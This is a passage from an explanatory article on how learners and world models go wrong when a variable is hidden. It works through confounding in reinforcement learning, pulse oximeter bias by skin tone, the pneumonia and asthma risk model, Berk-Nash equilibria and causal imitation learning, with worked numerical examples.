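|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Ball, except in one window between blocks and paddle | 60.7 → 10.7 | 24.2 → 12.1 |
| Breakout | Everything outside a random circle | 60.7 → 1.9 | 24.2 → 4.0 |
| Boxing | Score and clock | 84.2 → 86.9 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| Boxing | Opponent, 70 percent of the time | 84.2 → 56.5 | 86.2 → 52.7 |
| Gopher | Underground tunnels and holes | 3,235 → 1,521 | 3,812 → 936 |
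| BankHeist | City blocks, in 75 percent of frames | 562 → 850 | 1,016 → 43 |

Most of the omissions lowered the agents' scores, but hiding the score and clock in Boxing made almost no difference, presumably because an agent doesn't need either to land a punch. The averages are rough because each version had only three runs. For example, DreamerV3's average of 60.7 in normal Breakout has a spread of plus or minus 41.9.

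In BankHeist, where the player drives a robber's car around a city, DreamerV3 scored higher on average with the city blocks hidden. The researchers observed that it stayed near the city gates and crossed from one city to the next to rob the closest banks, so it had little need to see the blocks. STORM explored the cities, and its score collapsed. An agent can do well by avoiding the places where the hidden variable matters, which makes its score a poor measure of what its world model has learned.

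The researchers also tested the world models directly, with weaker results. In six BankHeist scenarios, they compared how well each model predicted the same outcome with the city blocks on the screen visible and with them hidden. DreamerV3's loss was 1.15 higher on average when the blocks were hidden, and the paper concludes that the model depends heavily on complete observations. But the difference was 6.02 in one scenario and averaged only 0.17 in the other five. STORM's loss was 3.32 lower on average with the blocks hidden. Losing information cannot improve an ideal predictor on average, so this result must come from errors in the model or from the choice of scenarios.

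Another test measured how much randomness the models predicted. The researchers changed BankHeist so that the robber jumped to a different city with probability 0.001 at each step, then repeated a single action for 1,000 steps. The variance of the game's states rose by about 300, while the models' predicted variance rose by about 0.01 or less. The paper's conclusion states that the models underestimate variance "by 300×", but 300 is a difference between variances, not a ratio. With this jump probability, 1,000 steps contain one jump on average, so the measured increase may depend on very few jumps.

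The jumps are also random events in the game itself. STORI has no matching variance test for hidden variables, so it does not show whether DreamerV3 and STORM treat the effects of a missing variable as randomness, as the coin learner does. Both models failed to account for the jumps, which suggests that actual world models may not learn the closest model.

### When another variable stands in

A learner without access to a variable may come to rely on a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for it because the two were correlated in the data. The drug dose was partly a proxy for severity, and apples were purely a proxy for diet. This can be useful. If nobody recorded diet, knowing who eats apples would improve predictions of heart disease. Problems arise when people treat the proxy as the thing itself, or when the relation between the two varies from case to case. (A later section deals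 with proxies that stop tracking their target altogether.)

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The gold standard for measuring it is a laboratory test of arterial blood, but hospitals use a proxy every day, the pulse oximeter. This device clips onto a finger and shines light through it at 660 and 940 nanometres. Haemoglobin absorbs the two wavelengths differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can estimate saturation from a ratio of absorbances. The reading also depends on skin pigmentation, so two patients with different saturations can get the same number.

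In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial oxygen saturation in American hospital patients. They counted how often the arterial saturation was below 88 percent when the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this happened in 11.7 percent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. In a second group, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding's group and most later researchers made claims about oximeters in general after pooling devices from several manufacturers.

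Another difficulty is that race is only a proxy for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They measured the skin tone of 903 intensive care patients in England with a spectrophotometer, and tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had given people for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. On average, all five gave readings 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin.

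Those seemingly small differences greatly increased the number of missed cases. When arterial saturation was 92 percent or lower, the oximeters still read above 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of measurements from patients with darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2 to 26.9 percent for patients with lighter skin. The miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for patients with darker skin, though false alarms were less common in that group.

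A simplified calculation shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92 percent and the device's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The device then reads above 94 only when its reading is more than 2 points too high, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. If pigmentation raises every reading by 1 point, a random error of just over 1 point is enough, and the miss rate rises about sevenfold to 15.9 percent. Martin and colleagues found that neither the average bias nor the overall accuracy measure that manufacturers must report adequately reflected these differences in diagnosis.

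Other research mostly agrees. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites nine publications that report more hidden low oxygen in Black patients, and one notable exception. Subtracting a fixed amount from each patient's readings would not fully correct the error. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, found that Black patients' readings were less precise as well as more biased. Even when a recent blood test had matched the oximeter, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one.

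The effect on patients' health is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, finds the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial and ethnic disparities in harm, although patients with undetected low blood oxygen fairly consistently do worse than others.

The error also spreads to anything that uses the readings as input. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that compared oxygen-based scoring with airflow measurements. The scoring identified roughly 20 percent fewer of the airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. A learner trained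 on such scores would learn to underestimate the disorder in Black patients.

Regulators have been slow to respond. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft of non-binding recommendations for testing and labelling the devices. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year.

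Manufacturers can improve the sensor in the meantime. Philips (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a new clip whose accuracy, according to the company, varies by less than 0.5 percent between light and dark skin groups. But Martin and colleagues found that overall accuracy can hide large differences in missed cases, so this figure alone does not show that the clip detects low oxygen equally well in both groups.

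### Misspecified relative to what?

Whether a model is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe. A model that predicts a patient's next oximeter reading might give every possible reading exactly the right probability, whatever the patient's skin tone. White and Berk would call this model correctly specified, because they compare a model with the distribution of the recorded data. But if the hospital treats the model's output as a prediction of blood oxygen, the prediction will be too high for many patients with dark skin.

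One can argue that a model that predicts its observations perfectly is not wrong, since nothing in its data could have corrected it, and that the fault lies with whoever labelled the readings "blood oxygen". Rosas and colleagues' result about indistinguishable simulations supports this view, because it is hard to see what an agent would gain by believing in one such world rather than the other. Many different hidden worlds can also produce the same observations. If a model had to match the true one in every detail, nearly every useful model would count as misspecified, and the term would be of little use.

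But people build models to act on the world, and a patient with low oxygen is in danger whatever the display shows. A model can also predict every past observation correctly and still fail as soon as somebody does something new.

Two models can explain the coin log, for example. In the first, there are two coins, and the log omits which one is in use. In the second, there is a single coin whose chance of heads depends on the earlier flips that day. The chance is 0.5 on the first flip, 0.82 after one head, and 0.89 after two, with a specific value for every other sequence of results. With the right values, the second model gives every possible day the same probability as the first, including 29.5 percent for five heads, so no log of ordinary flips, however long, would favour either model.

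Now suppose that instead of flipping the coin the first time, someone places it on the table with heads showing. The memory model predicts a 0.82 chance of heads on the next flip, but the two-coin model still predicts 0.5, because placing a coin by hand gives no clue to which of the two coins it is.

Rosas and colleagues' result does not justify the wrong model here, because it requires the two worlds to match under every available action, and placing the coin by hand is now one of those actions. It justifies ignoring only differences that no available action would reveal in the agent's observations, and even those can matter to someone else. A program that reads only oximeters may be unable to discover that a patient's blood oxygen is 87 percent, but the patient still needs treatment.

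It therefore makes sense to call a model misspecified only relative to a stated target, and to use whatever the decision depends on as that target. For the oximeter, the target is blood oxygen. Martin and colleagues could measure the error only because they had arterial samples to compare with the readings, and no number of extra finger readings could have replaced those samples.

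## Why the fitted model depends on how the data were collected

The drug in the earlier example looked harmful only because doctors had given larger doses to sicker patients. The learner's mistake came from the behaviour policy, the policy that chose the actions in the training data.

When a behaviour policy uses information that the model lacks, that information acts as a hidden confounder. Each recorded action is then evidence about the missing information, and the model learns correlations created by the policy as if they were properties of the environment.

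### Two bears in a forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a decision problem called AvoidFuzzyBear. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away. The best choice is to stay at home, because even an agent that always responds correctly to the bear averages only 0.5 in the forest.

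Suppose the agent plans with a partial model, a world model that uses only some of the information that affects the outcome. The model receives a sequence of actions, such as "visit the forest, then hug", and predicts the reward without representing the bear. Such models are useful when the observations are images, because predicting every intermediate image is slow and most of the detail is irrelevant to the decision. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a partial model.

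Suppose the training data come from an agent that hugged 90 percent of the teddies it met and 10 percent of the grizzlies. In 200 visits to the forest, it would typically have hugged 90 teddies and 10 grizzlies, for an average reward of (90 − 5)/100 = 0.85 per hug. The model therefore predicts a reward of 0.85 for visiting the forest and hugging, so the planner leaves home. But a plan to hug whatever appears has an expected reward of only 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

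The model has fitted the conditional distribution of the reward r,

P(r | forest, hug) = Σ P(bear | forest, hug) × P(r | bear, hug),

whereas the planner needs the distribution under intervention,

P(r | forest, do(hug)) = Σ P(bear | forest) × P(r | bear, hug).

Both sums run over the two bears, and they differ only in the weight each bear receives. Under intervention, each has a weight of 0.5, its frequency in the forest. In the conditional formula, Bayes' rule gives the weight as

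P(bear | forest, hug) = P(bear | forest) × π(hug | bear) / Σ P(bear′ | forest) × π(hug | bear′),

where π is the behaviour policy and the sum in the denominator again runs over both bears. The teddy's weight is then 0.9, because most hugs in the data were hugs of teddies. The next table shows how the prediction changes with the policy, although the forest stays the same.

| Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | Agent's average reward in the forest | Model's prediction for hugging | True value of always hugging |
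|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.175 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

The better the agent behaves, the more the model overestimates the reward for hugging. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern in FuzzyBear, a version of the problem without the option of staying home, when they generated 500 random policies and calculated the model each would produce. When staying home is an option and the agent responds correctly to both bears equally often, the planner wrongly leaves home once that rate exceeds about 73 percent. Testing the model on fresh episodes from the same agent would not reveal the error, because that agent's hugs do earn 0.85 on average.

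### Recording what the agent meant to do

Rezende and colleagues' repair gives the model one more input, a variable z that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. Everything the agent knows must pass through z to affect what it does. One candidate is the intended action, if the agent occasionally replaces the action it intended with a random one in order to explore. With z in the data, the effect of an action a is

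P(r | do(a)) = Σ P(z) × P(r | z, a),

where the sum runs over the values of z. Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment.

In the forest, the agent that identifies 90 percent of bears correctly intends to hug on half its visits, and the average reward for hugging on those visits is 0.85. On the other half it intends to run. If the random element makes it hug anyway, the bear is a grizzly nine times in ten, and the average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35. The average of 0.85 and −0.35 is 0.25, which is the correct value of always hugging, even though the model still has no representation of bears.

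The repaired model can also evaluate a plan that follows the agent's intention, whether that is to hug or to run. This plan is worth 0.425, so the planner stays at home. If the data came from the agent in the last row of the table, the planner could consider doing the opposite of what the agent intends, which is also worth 0.425.

The repair depends on the accidental hugs. In their experiments with planning by search, Rezende and colleagues set the probability of exploration at 1 percent. With two actions to choose from, an agent would then hug by accident once in every 200 times it intended to run, or once in every 400 visits to the forest. The estimate of −0.35 would rest on these few cases. Without exploration there would be none, and the formula could not be used.

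An engineer can also choose a richer z, such as the agent's whole internal state. This lets the model evaluate a wider range of plans, but a richer z is harder to predict and contains irrelevant detail. Whichever z the engineer chooses, the model can only evaluate policies that depend on the starting state, the earlier actions and z. The repair also protects only against changes in policy, so the predictions would be wrong again if grizzlies became more common.

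Rezende and colleagues trained policies entirely inside models of the forest problem, which were fitted to data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and responded correctly to 90 percent of bears. Over 50 runs, policies trained in the ordinary partial model earned less than 0.6 on average, although the model predicted more than 0.6. Policies trained in the repaired model earned the optimal reward, which that model predicted correctly. The repair also led to visibly higher scores in MiniPacman, a small game with randomly moving ghosts. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the repaired model correctly predicted food in about half of its simulated runs, while the ordinary model predicted it too often.

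MuZero's planning method did surprisingly well in these tests even with an ordinary partial model. Rezende and colleagues explain that the model's estimate for the first action is correct and that the bias enters only with the second. The agent decides to visit the forest before any bear appears, so the bear cannot influence that decision. A planner that relies mainly on its estimate for the first action is therefore less affected by the bias than one that searches further ahead.

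### When nobody saw the hidden state

The fitted model can depend on the behaviour policy even if that policy had no more information than the model. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) gives an example with two moves. Going up first leads to a state where going up again gives a reward of +10. Going down first leads to a state that looks the same, but where going up gives −10. A model that receives only the current observation and action will learn a reward of +10 for going up if the data came from a policy that went up twice, and −10 if they came from a policy that went down and then up. If an engineer used the first model to evaluate the second policy, it would predict a return of +10 when the actual return is −10.

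The confounder here is the first action, which determines the hidden state but is not an input to the model. Each model is still correct for the policy that produced its data. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the expected total reward. Their method uses this result by reweighting the data to resemble what the target policy, the one being evaluated, would have produced.

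Suppose the person who collected the data, the logger, chose each move by tossing a coin. The average recorded reward for going up on the second move is then 0. To evaluate the policy "down, then up", we weight each episode by the probability of its actions under that policy divided by their probability under the logger's policy. Episodes with those two moves have a weight of 1/(1/4) = 4, and all others have a weight of 0. The weighted average reward is −10, which is correct.

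This works without knowing the hidden states. The probability of an episode is the product of two parts, one from the policy's choices and one from the world's responses. The world's part is unknown, but it is the same under both policies, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. As the data grow, the weighted frequencies approach those the target policy would have produced, and the model fitted to them gives the right expected reward for that policy. Chaudhari and colleagues call the result an importance-weighted partial model. Each new target policy requires new weights and a newly fitted model.

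The method requires that the logger had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, and that the logger's action probabilities are known and depend only on recorded observations. If a doctor's choices depended on symptoms that nobody wrote down, we could not calculate the weights, because the doctor's part of the product would depend on those symptoms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 survey, therefore treats evaluation with confounded data as a separate problem that needs tools from causal inference.

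The weights become extreme on long episodes. If the logger picks one of two actions by coin toss at every step and the target policy always picks the same one, only one episode in 1,024 has a weight above zero after ten steps, and about one in a million after twenty. The estimate then depends on a handful of episodes and can change greatly from one dataset to another. Chaudhari and colleagues reduce this variance by limiting the weights, which introduces some bias. With these limits, the method still worked on a version of the arcade game Asterix in which episodes averaged about 100 steps. In most of their test problems, the unweighted model had an error that more data did not remove.

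Better statistical methods cannot always avoid this problem. In *Revealing After Overwriting*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which a hidden bit determines the final reward. The target policy always preserves the bit. The logger preserves it with probability 1/4 at each step and otherwise replaces it with a new random one. Two possible worlds differ only in how the first step sets the bit if the agent preserves it, and the target policy is worth 0.25 in one world and 0.75 in the other. An episode helps to tell the worlds apart only if the logger preserved the bit at every step before the last. With ten steps, this happens on average once in 262,144 episodes.

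By Luo and colleagues' theorem, any method given at most about 50,000 of these ten-step episodes will be wrong by more than 0.125 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two worlds. For twenty-step episodes, that number is about 53 billion. This is true even though the conditions for importance weighting all hold. The logger never sees the bit, its action probabilities are known, and each action always has a probability of at least 1/8. But the logger has a memory, and its choices depend on its earlier actions. Zhang and Jiang proved in 2025 that far fewer episodes suffice for loggers without memory under similar conditions, but they left open the case of loggers with memory. The construction is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often real data are this uninformative.

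### Pneumonia and asthma

A well-known medical case shows how policy dependence could harm people. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death.

Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk that this was because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care (Caruana, 2017). He said asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner.

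The missing variable in this case was the treatment. Suppose that 20 percent of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5 percent with intensive care, compared with 10 percent of other patients. If every asthmatic gets intensive care, a model without a column for treatment will rank them as the safer group. A hospital that then sent them home would raise their risk to 20 percent or more. The description of another talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also says that the lower risk holds only if doctors treat asthmatics quickly and aggressively.

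The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. Their neural networks were more accurate but had probably learned the same pattern in a form that nobody could inspect. The researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. Correcting the asthma pattern alone would not have been enough, since there could be others like it. A later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), lists several, including lower predicted risks for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain. Caruana considers the model in that talk a good one for health insurers but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model predicts how patients will do under the care they currently get, which is what an insurer wants to know.

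### A learner that collects its own data

So far, someone else has collected the data. If a learner acts on its own model, its actions determine the next data, which determine the next model. Those actions can expose the model's errors. For example, an agent that went to the forest and hugged every bear would soon find that hugging was worth 0.25. But a wrong model can also lead to actions whose results appear to confirm it.

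Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one government policy may fail under another because people adjust to the policy. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) analyses an example in which a government sets an inflation target and wants low inflation and low unemployment. Unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government's model omits the public's expectations and relates unemployment to inflation itself.

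Suppose unemployment averages 6 percent and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. The government aims for 3 percent inflation, the public expects 3 percent, and the actual figure varies a little by chance. The data then lie around the line

unemployment = 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation.

According to this line, zero inflation would raise unemployment to 7.5 percent. If the government minimises the sum of the squares of the two rates, its best inflation target on this model is 3 percent, which gives 36 + 9 = 45, compared with 56.25 for zero inflation. So it keeps that target, and the next year's data fall around the same line. In fact, if the government chose a target of zero, the public would come to expect it, unemployment would stay at 6 percent, and the sum would be only 36.

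Even a government that began with the best policy, an inflation target of zero, would abandon it. The line fitted to data from that policy is 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which makes a target of 2.4 percent look best. If the government refits the line after each change of target, the target rises to 2.88 percent, then 2.98 percent, and approaches 3 percent.

Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For a single learner, it consists of a policy σ and a belief that meet two conditions. The policy must be optimal given the belief, and the belief may include only the closest models, as measured on the data that the policy itself produces. For a signal s that the learner observes and an action x, the distance from the truth to a model θ is

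K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) × σ(x | s) × D(Q(· | s, x) ‖ Q_θ(· | s, x)),

where the sum runs over all signals and actions, Q is the true distribution of consequences, Q_θ is the model's distribution, and D is the divergence from the first section. Each action counts in proportion to how often the policy takes it. An action that the policy never takes counts for nothing, so the learner can hold almost any belief about it.

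Every problem with finitely many signals, actions and consequences has at least one such equilibrium. A Bayesian learner's behaviour may never settle, but if it does, it settles at one of these equilibria. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller chooses between prices of 2 and 10. The true demand is 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so the lower price earns more, 68 against 20. But every demand curve the seller considers is too flat. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting curve predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, which would earn 100. If the seller always charges 10, the best-fitting curves predict that the lower price would earn more. The seller therefore can't settle on either price, and the only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36.

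Wrong beliefs can also survive after the learner has tried every action many times. Esponda and Pouzo's third case is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent and the feedback has no effect, but the instructor assumes that students will repeat their first performance apart from the effect of the feedback and some noise. Students who did unusually well tend to do worse the second time, and those who did badly tend to do better, so praise seems to harm performance and criticism seems to improve it.

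The instructor therefore becomes more critical, until the harm to their reputation from criticising good work outweighs the supposed benefit. Depending on the size of that harm, the equilibrium might be to criticise everyone who performs less than one standard deviation above the average, which is 84 percent of students. The instructor then believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.53. Praise seems so harmful because it now goes only to the best performances, which tend to be followed by the largest drops.

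### When the confounder stays hidden

Suppose nobody recorded the bears or the agent's intentions. The data show only that the agent hugged on half its visits to the forest and that a hug gave a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise. The agent may have seen the bears and chosen well, as before. But the same data could come from a forest with a single kind of bear that reacts badly to one hug in ten, and an agent that hugged at random. The average reward for always hugging is 0.25 in the first forest and 0.85 in the second, and no method can tell from the data alone which value is right. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states the general rule that evaluating a policy from confounded data requires additional assumptions or additional variables.

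**Randomised actions.** If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to hug, its actions don't depend on the bear, and the average reward for hugging is 0.25 whether or not anyone recorded the bears. Likewise, if the instructor chose between praise and criticism at random, students of all abilities would get both, and the instructor would find that neither had any effect. The method assumes that chance alone determines the action and that every relevant action has some chance of being chosen. Rezende and colleagues warn that in complex environments a random policy needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations. Randomising can also be unethical. Caruana points out that collecting the correct data for asthma would mean withholding intensive care from some patients.

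**Proxies.** A recorded variable that depends on the confounder can sometimes replace it. Suppose the log includes the size of the tracks near each bear, and 80 percent of grizzlies leave large tracks, compared with 20 percent of teddies. The average reward would be 0.54 for hugs near large tracks and 0.96 for hugs near small ones. Since we know how often each kind of bear leaves large tracks, we can work out from the log that teddies received 69 percent of the hugs near large tracks and 97 percent of those near small tracks. We can then solve two equations to find the reward for hugging each kind of bear, which is 1 for teddies and −0.5 for grizzlies. The log and the track rates also imply that half of all the bears are teddies, so the average reward for hugging a bear is again 0.25.

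The calculation assumes that the tracks are related to the action and the reward only through the bear. It also requires the two bears to leave large tracks at different rates, because otherwise the two equations are the same. If the rates differ only slightly, small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. When nobody knows how reliable a proxy is, a second proxy can supply the missing information.

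Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use earlier and current observations as the two proxies. They assume that certain matrices relating the observations and the hidden state are invertible, which generalizes the requirement that the equations differ. They note that this assumption fails if the confounder is drawn independently at every step, because earlier observations then carry no information about its current value.

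The paper tests the method on simulated intensive care patients with four recorded health states and an unrecorded risk profile, either low or high, that influenced the doctors' choices. An ordinary model predicted the next hour well, but its errors grew quickly when it predicted several hours ahead. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second hour on, although the resulting treatment policy scored only about 1.4 percent higher. The simulation doesn't meet the paper's assumption, because four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, which a proxy with four values can't distinguish. The correction also applies only to the rewards, while the model's transitions still average over the risk profile in the proportions that the doctors' choices produced. The smaller errors are therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

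An extra sensor can also help, but only if its bias is known or can be measured. In Luo and colleagues' problem, reading the hidden bit before the logger replaces it is enough if the sensor's error rates are known. If they are unknown, the readings are not enough to distinguish the sensor's bias from the bit's frequency, and the number of episodes needed is again exponential in episode length. Luo and colleagues solve this by also taking some readings after a replacement. These contain no information about the old bit, but they can be used to calibrate the sensor because the new bit's frequency is known. With enough readings of both kinds, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on their length.

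**Sensitivity bounds.** Without randomisation or proxies, we can still ask how strong the confounding would have to be to change a decision. Suppose that in 100 visits the agent hugged the bear 50 times, with 45 good results and 5 bad ones, and ran away the other 50 times. We don't know how many of the 50 bears it ran from would have reacted badly to a hug. The overall odds of a hug were 1 to 1, and we assume that the hidden information changed these odds by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. For each bad hug in the data, the agent then ran from at most Γ bears that would have reacted badly.

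If Γ is 1, there is no confounding, and always hugging is worth 0.85. If Γ is 2, the 5 bad hugs correspond to at most 10 further bad outcomes among the runs, so the worst case is 85 good results and 15 bad ones, an average of 0.775. The same reasoning gives a best case of about 0.89. If Γ is 9, the range is 0.25 to 0.92. The lower end is the true value in the original forest, where the odds of a hug were 9 to 1 for teddies and 1 to 9 for grizzlies.

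Visiting the forest to hug looks better than staying at home, even in the worst case, as long as Γ is below about 4.3. But the data contain no information about Γ, so someone has to judge from other knowledge how much the agent could have seen and how strongly it would have responded. If a Γ of 5 is plausible, the data do not justify leaving home. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, addresses a different problem, data with too few of the situations that would arise under a new policy, and similarly recommends reporting a range of values for the policy and waiting for more data before using it. With confounded data, waiting helps only if the new data include randomised actions or a measurement of what the agent saw.

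## Imitating someone who saw more

An imitation learner copies an expert instead of working out which actions bring the most reward. It gets a log of observations and the expert's actions, usually without rewards, so it depends on the expert having acted well. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the recorded observation, then acts on its predictions. If the expert also responded to something the log leaves out, that variable is a hidden confounder of the kind described in the previous section. The learner can then reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly and still do badly.

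*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a human driver who hears car horns and a learner that has only video. In the simplified version, three numbers describe the cars in front, behind and to the side. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The right action always has the same value as the horn, so the driver copies the horn and earns a reward of 1 every time.

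A learner with cameras on all sides can't hear the horn but can work out its value from the three numbers, so it also earns 1. Without the side camera, the horn is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the learner sees in front and behind, so either action is right half the time. Every policy that uses only those two views has an expected reward of 0.5, and neither more demonstrations nor a larger network can raise it.

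### When copying is enough

The driver's actions look random to a learner without the side camera, but this may be harmless. If a driver chose between two equally good lanes according to the song on the radio, a clone that chose at random would do just as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for telling the harmless cases from the harmful ones when there is a single decision.

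The test needs a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Their main example uses drones that film a highway from above. The drones record the speeds and positions of a car and the one in front of it, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver behind can see. The important arrows are

acceleration ← tail light → reward

acceleration → reward

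Speed and position affect all three variables. To apply the test, we first delete the arrows that leave the action, because they carry the action's own effects. We then check whether holding some set of recorded variables fixed blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. Here the path through the tail light stays open because nobody recorded the light. In the numerical version, the driver earns a reward of 1 and the clone earns 0.5.

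If the tail light affected the driver's acceleration but not the reward, holding speed and position fixed would block every path. The clone would then choose each acceleration as often as the driver did at that speed and position, and would earn the same reward on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method works whenever a suitable set of variables exists, and that no method is guaranteed to match the expert without one.

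The test only determines what is guaranteed, because the diagram shows which variables affect each other but not how strongly. Suppose the number for the side car were 1 only 1 percent of the time. The diagram would be the same and the test would still fail, but a learner that always assumed a 0 would earn 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also show that the frequencies in the log sometimes make exact imitation possible when the diagram alone does not.

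Being able to match an expert is also different from being able to evaluate a policy. In another of their examples, the expert copies a hidden coin toss, a recorded variable then copies the expert's action, and the reward is 1 if that variable equals the toss. The expert always earns 1, and every imitator averages 0.5. If the log included rewards, an analyst could calculate that 0.5 in advance, but this would not help anyone match the expert. Conversely, an imitator can match an expert even when the log has no rewards and nobody can tell how well either performs.

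Several decisions in a row make the problem harder. Suppose two hidden bits come from fair coin tosses. The expert sees the first bit and copies it as its first action. A display then shows 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and the expert copies the display as its second action. The reward is 1 if the two actions differ exactly when the second bit is 1, so the expert always earns 1. An imitator sees the display but not the first bit, so it learns nothing about the second bit, and every policy it could follow earns 0.5 on average.

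The usual way to extend the test to several decisions is to examine each action with the later ones held at fixed values, and this problem passes that test. But an imitator will choose its later actions from what it sees. Kumor and colleagues therefore start from the last action and work backwards, redrawing the diagram each time so that the imitator makes all the later choices. In the redrawn diagram, the first bit affects the display, the display affects the second action, and the second action affects the reward. This path links the expert's first action to the reward, and the imitator can't block it by holding anything fixed.

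The new test also passes an action if it no longer affects the reward once the imitator makes the later choices. So an early mistake does no harm if a later action, based on better information, makes up for it. Kumor and colleagues prove that their test, like the one for single decisions, is necessary and sufficient.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

In the log of the two-bit problem, the expert's first action reveals the first bit because the expert copied it, whereas the imitator's own first action reveals nothing. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a model makes errors when it treats both actions as evidence, and call these errors self-delusions.

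In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from a log that shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box with probability 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

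P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1,

so the model predicts a prize with certainty. As a prediction about the expert, this is right.

Now the model acts in the expert's place. Its inputs don't include the arrangement, so it picks a box at random, in line with its predictions. If it then processes its own choice as if the expert had made it, it again predicts a prize in the chosen box with probability 1, whichever box that is. The true probability is 1/2. The model would also be overconfident if the expert were imperfect. With an expert who is right nine times in ten, it would predict a prize with probability 0.9.

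Treating the choice as an intervention removes the error. The model chose without knowing the arrangement, so its choice is no evidence about it, and both arrangements keep a probability of 1/2:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The observed contents of the box are still evidence. For a series of decisions, Ortega and colleagues therefore treat past actions as interventions and past observations as ordinary evidence.

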